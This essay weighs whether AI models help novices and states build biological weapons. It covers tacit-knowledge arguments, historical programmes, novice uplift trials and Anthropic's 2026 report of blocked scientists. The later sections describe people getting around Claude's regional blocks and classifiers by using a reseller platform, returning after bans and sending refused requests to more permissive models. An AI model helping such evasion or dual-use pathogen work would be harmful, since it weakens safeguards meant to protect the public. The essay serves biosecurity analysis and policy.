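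Moulange claims less than the podcast's heading for this part of the interview, "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". He says the result refutes the idea that the barrier could never be overcome, but he grants that such a test cannot easily cover physical skills like holding a pipette. He also complains that many security experts who still cite the barrier have never heard of the test. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2026 article does not discuss the test.

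Götting explains the scores by suggesting that people may call this knowledge "tacit" because, unlike a language model, they cannot hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them. If so, some of what looked like a special kind of knowledge consisted of many ordinary facts.

But the human scores are also a reason for caution about the test. Virologists who get four out of five questions wrong still work as virologists. They can look things up, ask a colleague or try again, and they presumably have skills the questions do not measure. So a high score is good evidence that a model can diagnose problems, but weaker evidence that someone using it could do a virologist's job.

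### Where they disagree

Much of this dispute is about what "tacit knowledge" means. Brent and McKelvey define it as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people cannot easily articulate, so it stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. On that definition, every tip a model writes down makes the barrier smaller. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks such tips were only ever a small part of the barrier.

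One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples illustrates the dispute. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western scientists thought were made up. After the Soviet Union broke up, a former Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts the trick, which was to grease a thread with oil from human skin instead of animal fat. The trick fits in one sentence, so Brent and McKelvey could say that a language model would have supplied it. For Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the important part is that the British scientists then needed about a year of practice to get the same results.

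Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, offers a more useful way to divide tacit knowledge in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He expects AI assistants to do little for "somatic" knowledge, meaning muscle memory, at least until laboratory robots take over more of the handling. He expects more help with "weak" tacit knowledge, such as undocumented changes to a procedure that people could describe if asked, and with "communal" knowledge, which he describes as combining many areas of expertise. An AI system that covers several fields could plausibly help with that. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses "communal" to mean what a particular team has learned by working together, which a model could not get from text.

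Sandbrink also answers her argument about secrecy. He writes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, so AI that let a few people do the work of many would especially help a hidden programme. I think this is the strongest point on his side, because a group that needs fewer colleagues has fewer people to vet for loyalty and fewer who might talk.

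They also have different weapons in mind. Stepnogorsk made anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person, so production and delivery were a large part of the work. Moulange is mainly worried about viruses that could cause a pandemic, for which the scale of production matters less. Stepnogorsk is therefore a weaker guide to his scenario than to an anthrax attack. However, the Soviet smallpox weapon was contagious, and its producers still needed the designers. The focus on pandemics also has critics. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of a US defence agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that the field focuses too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and organised groups.

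Who uses the AI also matters. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects a civilian biologist to learn faster than a beginner, and a former weapons scientist faster still. She does not rule out that AI could help any of them. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a review of her earlier book, Adalja (2015) points out that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never claimed large-scale production was impossible, only that it was most likely in certain settings. She objects that each new technology takes the debate "from zero to 100", and thinks it more useful to ask whether the technology helps by half a percent or by ten. She accepts that ten percent would be a lot.

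Some disagreements about facts remain. One is how often AI guidance is wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says it can contain critical errors that a beginner would not notice. This is probably Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's weakest point now, because Sandbrink predicted in 2023 that made-up answers would largely disappear as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since. Another disagreement is whether a beginner can turn correct guidance into working biology, which needs to be tested in laboratory trials.

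They also interpret Aum's failure differently. Sandbrink thinks a chatbot might have cleared up Endo's confusion about his agents and helped when his experiments failed, and Moulange says AI could now help with the kinds of mistakes on the public record. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that Aum had problems with its strain, its preparation and the cult as a place to do science, and that fixing one or two of these would not have fixed the rest. Her side better explains why Aum failed as badly as it did, but good advice might still have made a difference.

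They also disagree about whether attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out or because few have the skill. According to Transformer, the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine a year, and hardly any biologist has ever attacked anyone. That suggests a lack of intent, but if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that civilian training does not transfer easily to weapons, most of those PhDs never had the relevant skills. Moulange adds that Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, told a Senate committee that some actors do want to use biological weapons strategically, but the evidence Alstott cited is classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

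### Warnings that create intent

Sandbrink also argues that AI assistants could raise the risk of misuse even if they are no good at biology, by making a laboratory feat look achievable. More people may then try it, which makes it more likely that one of them succeeds. The British physicists kept trying for a year partly because they had seen somebody else get the result.

A public warning can have the same effect. After the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, a journalist in Kabul bought two computers that had reportedly come from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief. The files included an April 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. According to the Combating Terrorism Center article, al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying that people could make them simply from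 easily available materials. In May 1999, al-Qaeda started a programme with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

The de-skilling narrative itself caught al-Zawahiri's attention. Pita and Gunaratna think he may have had in mind William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half the people in Washington.

Other accounts put less weight on the warnings. George Tenet, a former CIA director, wrote that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after Aum's subway attack. Harmouch (2026) describes a long-standing ambition, which bin Laden called a religious duty. These accounts are compatible, since al-Qaeda's leaders may have wanted some weapon of mass destruction anyway, and American warnings may have pointed them towards a biological one. The message is good evidence of what al-Zawahiri thought,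 but it is a single message, and nobody knows how many other people have heard such warnings and done nothing.

The programme's first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, could not get a dangerous strain and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree and lost his laboratory in the invasion. He tried to start again in Indonesia, but the microbiologist he approached at a research institute there refused to help.

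I would not rely on the exaggeration being harmless, or even useful. It led al-Qaeda to put effort into something it was bad at, but that only helps while the weapons are difficult to develop. If AI makes them easier, the same kind of warning would attract people to a project with a better chance of success.

The warnings now come from the people who build AI. HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence, Ebola, and the Rising Threat of Jihadi Bioterrorism* collects several, including one from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at the Nobel banquet in 2024 and one from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in 2025 that "the world is not taking us seriously." Bergen takes this alarm more seriously than the one after 2001 because it comes from industry leaders rather than politicians. But knowing about AI models does not make industry leaders experts on weapons programmes, and a would-be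 attacker hears much the same message from them as from politicians.

Silence would also do harm, because lawmakers and companies are unlikely to pay for safeguards against a danger nobody mentions. A reasonable compromise is to tell the people who can fix the safeguards exactly which ones are weak, and to avoid telling everyone else that the weapons are easy to make. The evidence from Stepnogorsk suggests that anthrax weapons were not easy to make, even for a state.

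## Trials of novices using AI at the computer and at the bench

In the summer of 2025, a research group called Active Site tested whether a beginner with good guidance could get biology to work. The historical cases, including Stepnogorsk and Aum Shinrikyo, cannot settle this question because they predate language models. Active Site gave 153 novices the use of a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks, and gave about half of them AI as well as the internet.

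Earlier bench studies were too small to be conclusive. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot with eight people. Claude did not seem to help, but the work was fairly basic, and even the people with only the internet did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may matter less than many had suggested. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another pilot, with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a bench. Anthropic then helped pay for the larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

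### The bench trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a trial in which a computer program randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group, so that access to AI should be the only systematic difference between them. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being assigned to a group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

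Over 39 sessions of four hours each, participants worked alone on five types of task: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the "core sequence", a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to pick supplies from a list that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked. The organisers blocked email and messaging so nobody could ask an expert. They also used harmless materials and kept the tasks from forming a single process.

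The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from, and the team had registered its main measure of success before the trial began. On that measure, the AI group did no better:

| Type of task | Succeeded with AI and internet (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
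| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **Whole core sequence** | **4** | **5** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so 1 means no difference. The 95% interval is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. Every interval in the table includes 1.

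The benefit of AI was closest to clear in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded, a statistically significant difference by the usual standard. But the team tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and leaving out people with poor attendance can upset the balance that randomisation creates.

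### What nine completions can show

Of all participants, 6% finished the core sequence, far fewer than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. In a companion survey, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 12% and 27%, respectively.

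With so few completions, one or two people can substantially change the estimated effect. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18, and AI would have seemed to help slightly. Given the internet group's five completions, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be significant under the trial's own test, so even doing twice as well as the internet group could have produced a null result.

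The interval is wide for the same reason. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing to a quarter of what it would be without AI, perhaps by giving bad advice, and with AI multiplying that chance by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, with completions this rare, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

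Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". Whether an effect counts as large depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In percentage points, the interval runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. That rules out the 15-point gain the forecasters expected, at least for these models and these novices. But in a chain of probabilities that multiply, the ratio matters. The trial cannot exclude a rise from 6% to 12%, which would double the risk if nothing else changed.

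The team also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86%. The 1.42 figure is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

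The AI group also got further through the work. The team divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step is also counted for every earlier one. A separate analysis that allows for this put the probability of a benefit at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Someone who gets further in eight weeks may well finish in sixteen, but the trial lasted only eight weeks and could not test this.

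### The computer study

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer). They gave novices eight sets of questions and programming tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

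The figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since the paper labels its interval that way. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is still a big improvement, though these novices got most answers wrong even with AI.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four test sets that had an expert score. On the virology troubleshooting test that Moulange relies on, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, while experts scored 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% with the internet and 41% with AI, while experts scored 31%. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 33% against 25% for novices with AI.

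These comparisons are weaker than they look. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Ten people, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Alternating is a good way to cancel out differences in ability, but the sample is small. Another 47 people, with scientific training and programming experience, did the coding tasks. Some participants in both groups had tested language models before, so they may have used AI better than an ordinary beginner would.

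AI failed to help on only one set of tasks, a long virology problem for which every participant received the key scientific paper at the start. The internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI is most useful for finding the right source, and that handing out the paper removed that step. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so their explanation is only a reasonable guess.

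Models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI. In molecular biology, the models scored 49%, about twice as much as novices with AI. On the pathogen test, the two scored the same. On very hard academic questions, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, so the novices contributed something there. Overall, many participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answer.

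### Why AI helped less at the bench

The two studies used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results must come mostly from the tasks and the people.

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) mislead because experts write them in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or be able to spot a bad answer, as an expert would. Novices in the computer study gained a lot on questions written by experts, which seems to contradict this, but they were given the questions and could simply pass them to a model. At the bench, a novice whose cells are dying has to work out what to ask.

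*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) shows that physical skill, the other obvious explanation, cannot be the whole one. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, a problem a computer can solve. By the trial's original count, 56 people had asked for the right pieces and only 12 of them succeeded, which made it look as if most people failed at the physical work.

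Many of the 56, however, had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked each person's last attempt and found that only 33 had used the right pieces, and only 29 of those had also used a suitable method. If 12 of 29 succeeded, the success rate for the work by hand was about 41%, not 21%. In the transcripts, the models had often given wrong advice.

A rough calculation shows how much difference better advice could make. Sixty people in the AI group asked for materials. If all of them had started with the right pieces and method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task, compared with 14 in the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly in spite of bad advice may also have been better with their hands, and the rest might have failed later for some other reason. The calculation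 also covers only one of the three tasks in the core sequence. Still, it means that the null result was partly due to errors that a better model would not make.

The trial also found that some bench skills are easier than their reputation suggests. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells. This fits the argument in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) that people can learn basic bench skills in weeks, although expert judgement takes years. However, much of the evidence on this side comes from one organisation, SecureBio, whose staff wrote that article and co-wrote both the reanalysis and the computer study.

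### When people trusted the models

Between the second and eighth weeks at the bench, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them. People in the internet group, who were not allowed to use the models, became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users were probably reacting to the models and not just to a hard task.

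The AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but use varied widely, and some participants hardly used the models. Heavy users were not noticeably better at growing cells. Forty percent of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong. Scores on a standard reasoning test predicted success at growing cells better than any measure of AI use did.

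Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues think this is because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to show than to describe. That seems plausible, but AI users could choose between models from three companies, which may have split their votes for AI. People are also not very good judges of what helps them. In the computer study, 35% of AI users rated explanations as the most useful kind of help, and only 12% chose error detection. Yet AI led to many more corrections of major errors and no clear increase in people explaining things for themselves, so the corrections are the more likely reason for AI users' better scores.

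In the computer study, Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of participants tried to check what a model had told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. But participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The models were usually better than the novices on these questions, so a novice who overruled a model was usually making a mistake.

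The same habit would have been much riskier in the DNA task at the bench, where the models were often wrong. How much a novice should trust a model depends on how good it is at that particular task, which a novice cannot judge. Experienced biologists have less of this problem because they can recognise some bad advice.

AI also made people more confident. Participants in both conditions of the computer study were overconfident, but those with AI were somewhat better at judging their own answers. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without AI. Participants with AI also expressed more frustration, perhaps because the models' answers were long and hard to read. Language models did much of the coding of these attitudes, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. AI may encourage more attempts, as Sandbrink feared, but those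 attempts may well fail, since participants with AI were wrong more than half the time even when they said they were certain.

### What the trials leave out

Neither trial tried to imitate a weapons programme. The novices in the bench trial had easier work than an attacker would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and supplies and did not need to hide anything. A real group would have to find the money, buy the equipment without attracting attention and build a place to work.

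Other omissions may make the task harder than a real attempt would be. Participants worked alone and had no teacher, whereas a real group could divide the work, recruit a biologist or send someone to learn from experienced people, as in Vogel's poliovirus case. But teamwork also causes problems, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of secret programmes shows, so it isn't obvious how a trial of teams would turn out.

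The bench trial gave each person at most 156 hours over eight weeks, equal to about four full-time weeks, and banned study at home. The trained staff at Stepnogorsk took five years. An attacker with a year to spare could make many more attempts. AI might then matter less, because a patient person can eventually find the answer on the internet, or it might matter more, because it could keep someone from giving up. The trial was too short to show which is true.

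Motive is the hardest thing for these trials to reproduce. The bench trial paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Most participants who answered the written questions in the computer study were also paid by the hour, with no reward for a good score. Breivik worked on his bomb because he wanted to kill people, and an ethics board is unlikely to approve a trial that reproduces that motive. Highly motivated people might learn to use the models much better than students do, or they might do worse because they are paranoid or in a hurry.

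The bench trial ran with the models' safety filters off, and about 90% of AI users in the computer study gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards. The results therefore mostly show what the models can do for someone who already has full access, which is only one part of the risk of misuse.

### What has changed since mid-2025

A null result from one generation of models can quickly become outdated. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment in which language models made no significant difference to people's plans for biological attacks. In Anthropic's later trials, which had a similar design, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used its Claude 4 models, with safeguards removed, scored much higher than the internet group and made far fewer critical errors. These trials tested only written plans, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but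 the bench result could become outdated in the same way.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they respond better to badly written questions. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but they tested the newer models' advice without giving it to any novices, and some of the improvement could disappear when beginners have to act on it.

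Newer models also have trouble with some of the judgement that laboratory work needs. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records, gave AI agents everything the scientists knew at the time, and asked them what to do next. The best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The criteria were based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

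The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar split in December 2025. Models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to design a piece of DNA from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). That is close to the step where the models misled Active Site's novices. AISI's more recent biology test, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), took place entirely on computers. OpenAI's November 2026 safety report on GPT-6.2 included a laboratory workflow, but it was simulated, as Turner explains in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

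No bench trial of novices as large as Active Site's seems to have been published since, so as of early December 2026 nobody has measured how much current models help a beginner at the bench. The 2025 result may not apply to these models, but it would be a mistake to assume that the uplift is now large, because better advice does not improve a person's sterile technique and newer tests still show weaknesses in planning.

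One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, argues for running such trials about every six months. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was under way, and companies usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial like this one. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, and adding another model is cheap once the participants are there. Staff are harder to find than money, as the trial took four people more than a year, and a study of whether AI helps teams of experts would be harder still.

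Trials could also compare one generation of models with the next. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave people either an older or a newer model for the same eight-hour programming task. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A similar trial at the bench would directly test whether 2026 models help novices more than 2025 models did, but it would still need an internet-only group to measure the total uplift.

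Repeat trials would be most useful if governments and companies decided beforehand how to respond to the results. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. After they had seen Active Site's result and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk moved much closer together. The METR article argues that companies should build their safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, since good filters take months to develop. It accepts that a company could release a model first and tighten its safeguards if a later trial found a problem, but not if the model's weights are open, because the company would no longer control it.

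## Scientists whose use of Claude was blocked in 2026

The participants in Active Site's trial were beginners working with harmless materials. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published five cases in which working scientists had used Claude for research that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Some apparently had access to dangerous viruses. All were in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude and had bypassed the controls meant to keep them out.

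The company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. "We do not assert that they intended harm," it wrote, adding that naming them could put them in danger. As far as it knew, no other private company had published evidence of this kind.

### The five cases

| Subject | Institution | Stated purpose | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Civilian researchers, with the work planned at a military research institute | A grant application to study what makes the virus more harmful | Gain-of-function research at a military site |
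| Avian influenza | An institution the company calls credible | To understand how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease | The results could help someone create a pandemic strain, and an accident could be costly |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory with high-containment facilities | A grant application to study how these viruses resist the immune system | The knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus as well as weaken one |
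| Venom toxins | A state-supported research programme | New painkillers and antidepressants | Some of the toxins are under export controls because they could incapacitate people |
| Bacterial toxins and a viral protein | A national public research programme | Largely medical | The researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports |

Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Scientists do it partly to prepare for changes that might happen in nature. Chikungunya can cause months of pain and has no licensed treatment, so there are good medical reasons to study it.

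"Blocked" meant different things in different cases. In the chikungunya case, a classifier (a program that screens requests) stopped Claude from helping with the grant application in May 2026. Anthropic then investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. It banned the accounts and told other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days. The platform later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and Claude itself helped edit the results of the same chikungunya research.

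The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger ones block this kind of research. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis, and counts this as a success for its safeguards. That is partly fair, since a stronger model would have helped more, but a researcher who kept using Claude for weeks presumably found it useful.

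In the other three cases, Claude did most of what the scientists asked. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the statistical plans. The classifier let this through because the project aimed to weaken the virus. It also let through most of the toxin research, as its designers intended. They built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the toxin researchers were experts working on new molecules that could become medicines.

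### What the company could see

An AI company sees parts of a research project that outsiders rarely see. Anthropic could read draft grant applications and progress reports, follow one researcher's questions for weeks, and check how someone had set up an account. In the bird flu case, the data labels suggested that the research group probably had samples of the virus. A single message about any of these projects might have looked routine.

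But Anthropic could not see the laboratories, or what anyone did with Claude's answers. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz for the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The scientists themselves might not know. According to Anthropic's report, the Soviet weapons organisation Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Some learned its real purpose only after a promotion.

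This makes a scientist's own account of a project weak evidence in either direction. Sophisticated weapon developers would probably describe their research as medical, as Anthropic argues, but so would nearly everyone whose research really is medical. If an innocent description counts as evidence of deception, an honest scientist can't show that her work is legitimate by describing it, so the evidence has to come from outside the conversation.

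The company also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts and judged most of them ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. It did not say how many fell into each group. "Dual-use potential" is a much weaker finding than a link to weapons, so the review does not show that any of the 35 served a weapons programme. The CNN report by McPhillips, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all 35 as having "potentially concerning activity", which obscures the main result that most were ordinary civilian science.

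Anthropic told Volz that it blocked the research despite its doubts because missing a real weapons project could have severe consequences. In both toxin cases, it banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions, which it could enforce without deciding what the research was for.

### Weapons developers or ordinary scientists

Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, read the report before its release. He told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He argued that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons, so the United States must keep these models from their researchers.

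Weber's premise is stronger for some countries than for others. The biological part of the US State Department's (2025) annual report on arms control compliance has sections on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the report's assessment that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme. The Washington Times (2025) writes that the report also describes Chinese military research on biology and toxins with potential military applications, some of it using AI. An earlier edition was more cautious about China than Weber is, stating that the United States did not have enough information to determine whether China had eliminated its old programme, according to The Dispatch's *State Department Report Highlights World’s Deadliest Weapons*.

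Even if all three countries have weapons programmes, that does not show which of their scientists work in those programmes. A country with a secret programme still needs vaccines and painkillers, and most of its biologists work on ordinary problems. Weber may know more than the published report contains, but the report does not identify any of these scientists as a weapons developer.

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thinks nobody can tell from these cases whether the research had any connection to a weapons programme. Gounder, in *Anthropic report* (2026), quotes him as saying that the pathogens involved are endemic in parts of the world and threaten public health now, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. He adds that a military institute may have ordinary reasons to study disease, as the US military does to protect its troops. To judge a project,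 he would want to know:

- what the researcher has published and is interested in
- what the institution does and whom it is affiliated with
- who pays for the research
- whether other evidence points to an active weapons programme in that country.

Koblentz's point about endemic diseases fits the virus cases better than the toxin cases, where the worry is what someone might design. His tests can also fail. The Soviet virus institute Vector recruited leading civilian virologists, whose earlier publications would probably have looked reassuring. Still, his tests are much better than guessing from a grant application. Outsiders cannot apply them here because Anthropic withheld the scientists' names. This protects the scientists from false accusations but also prevents them from responding to any.

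An expert in AI and biosecurity who asked Gounder not to name them said the cases are also compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same help that their American and European colleagues get.

There is fairly good evidence that ordinary researchers use unofficial resellers of AI models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 187 academic papers whose authors had done so. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of these papers, and most of the authors worked in places such as China, where some companies restrict access. The audit does not treat using a reseller as misconduct in itself, since researchers may face high prices and pressure to publish as well as regional blocks.

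Anthropic treats efforts to get round its controls as a warning sign, and Koblentz agrees that they could reflect a wish for secrecy. But anyone in a blocked country has to get round the block to use Claude, so doing so mostly shows where a user lives. Secrecy beyond what a user needs for access should count for more. The strongest example is the request for vague progress reports, though the researcher who made it might have wanted to protect an unpublished discovery.

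Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who also saw the report early, took a view closer to Weber's. She told Volz that it provided real-world evidence of bad actors covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. Her claim goes further than Anthropic's own conclusion, quoted in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). The company takes the cases as evidence that state actors of concern support significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls, but not as evidence of an imminent threat from Claude's help. Anthropic's reading is the most defensible of the alarmed ones because it does not depend on what any particular scientist intended.

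### What a military tie adds

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much an institution's military ties should affect a reviewer's judgment of a project. Suppose a company flags 10,000 biology projects, and 1% of them are for weapons. Half of the weapons projects and 10% of the others come from institutions with military ties.

Of the 100 weapons projects, 50 have a military tie. Of the 9,900 other projects, 990 have one. A reviewer who picks a project with a military tie therefore has this chance of having found a weapons project:

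P(weapons, given a military tie) = 50 / (50 + 990) ≈ 4.8%

A military tie raises the probability that a project is for weapons from 1% to about 5%. That large increase is a sensible reason to look more closely, but about 19 in 20 projects with military ties are still innocent. People often overestimate the probability because they remember that half of weapons projects have a military tie and forget how many other projects do.

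Someone who knows the country well could change the answer a lot. In some countries the armed forces run many ordinary hospitals and laboratories, so a military tie would mean little. An area specialist might also know that a particular institute once made weapons and now publishes almost nothing. **The numbers in this table are also invented.**

| What the specialist knows | Share of projects that serve weapons | Weapons projects with this feature | Other projects with this feature | Chance that a project with this feature serves weapons |
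|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that there is a military tie | 1% | 50% | 10% | about 5% |
| The military also runs much of the country's ordinary medical research | 1% | 50% | 40% | about 1% |
| The country probably has a large active weapons programme | 5% | 50% | 10% | about 21% |
| This institute once made weapons and now publishes almost nothing | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | about 50% |

So the same military tie could mean a chance of 1% or 21%, depending on the country. The institute's history matters more than the tie because very few civilian projects would have a similar history. This is Koblentz's argument in mathematical form, and it gives AI companies a good reason to employ people who know the languages and scientific institutions of the countries they worry about, since biological expertise would not supply this information.

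Reviewers also have to avoid counting the same clue twice. Suppose state funding, like a military tie, is five times as common among weapons projects as among other projects. If the state funds every military institute, the funding adds no information once the reviewer knows about the tie, and the estimate should stay at about 5%. Treating the two as separate clues would wrongly raise it to about 20%.

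The share of flagged projects that serve weapons is the hardest number to find. Nobody outside government knows it, and perhaps nobody inside does either. Governments have also struggled to identify weapons programs. The Arms Control Association reported that during George W. Bush's presidency, the State Department listed six countries, including Cuba, as having or pursuing biological weapons. A senior official admitted that checking compliance with the treaty banning such weapons was a "real challenge". The biological part of the department's 2025 report has no section on Cuba, so either Cuba or the American assessment of it has changed.

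### The cost of a mistake

Blocking a project can be justified even if there is only a 5% chance that it is a weapons project. In the first example, the company would stop about 20 innocent projects for every weapons project. That is worthwhile if helping one weapons project does more than 20 times as much harm as turning away one innocent scientist. If the weapon might start a pandemic, the harm could easily be far more than 20 times as great.

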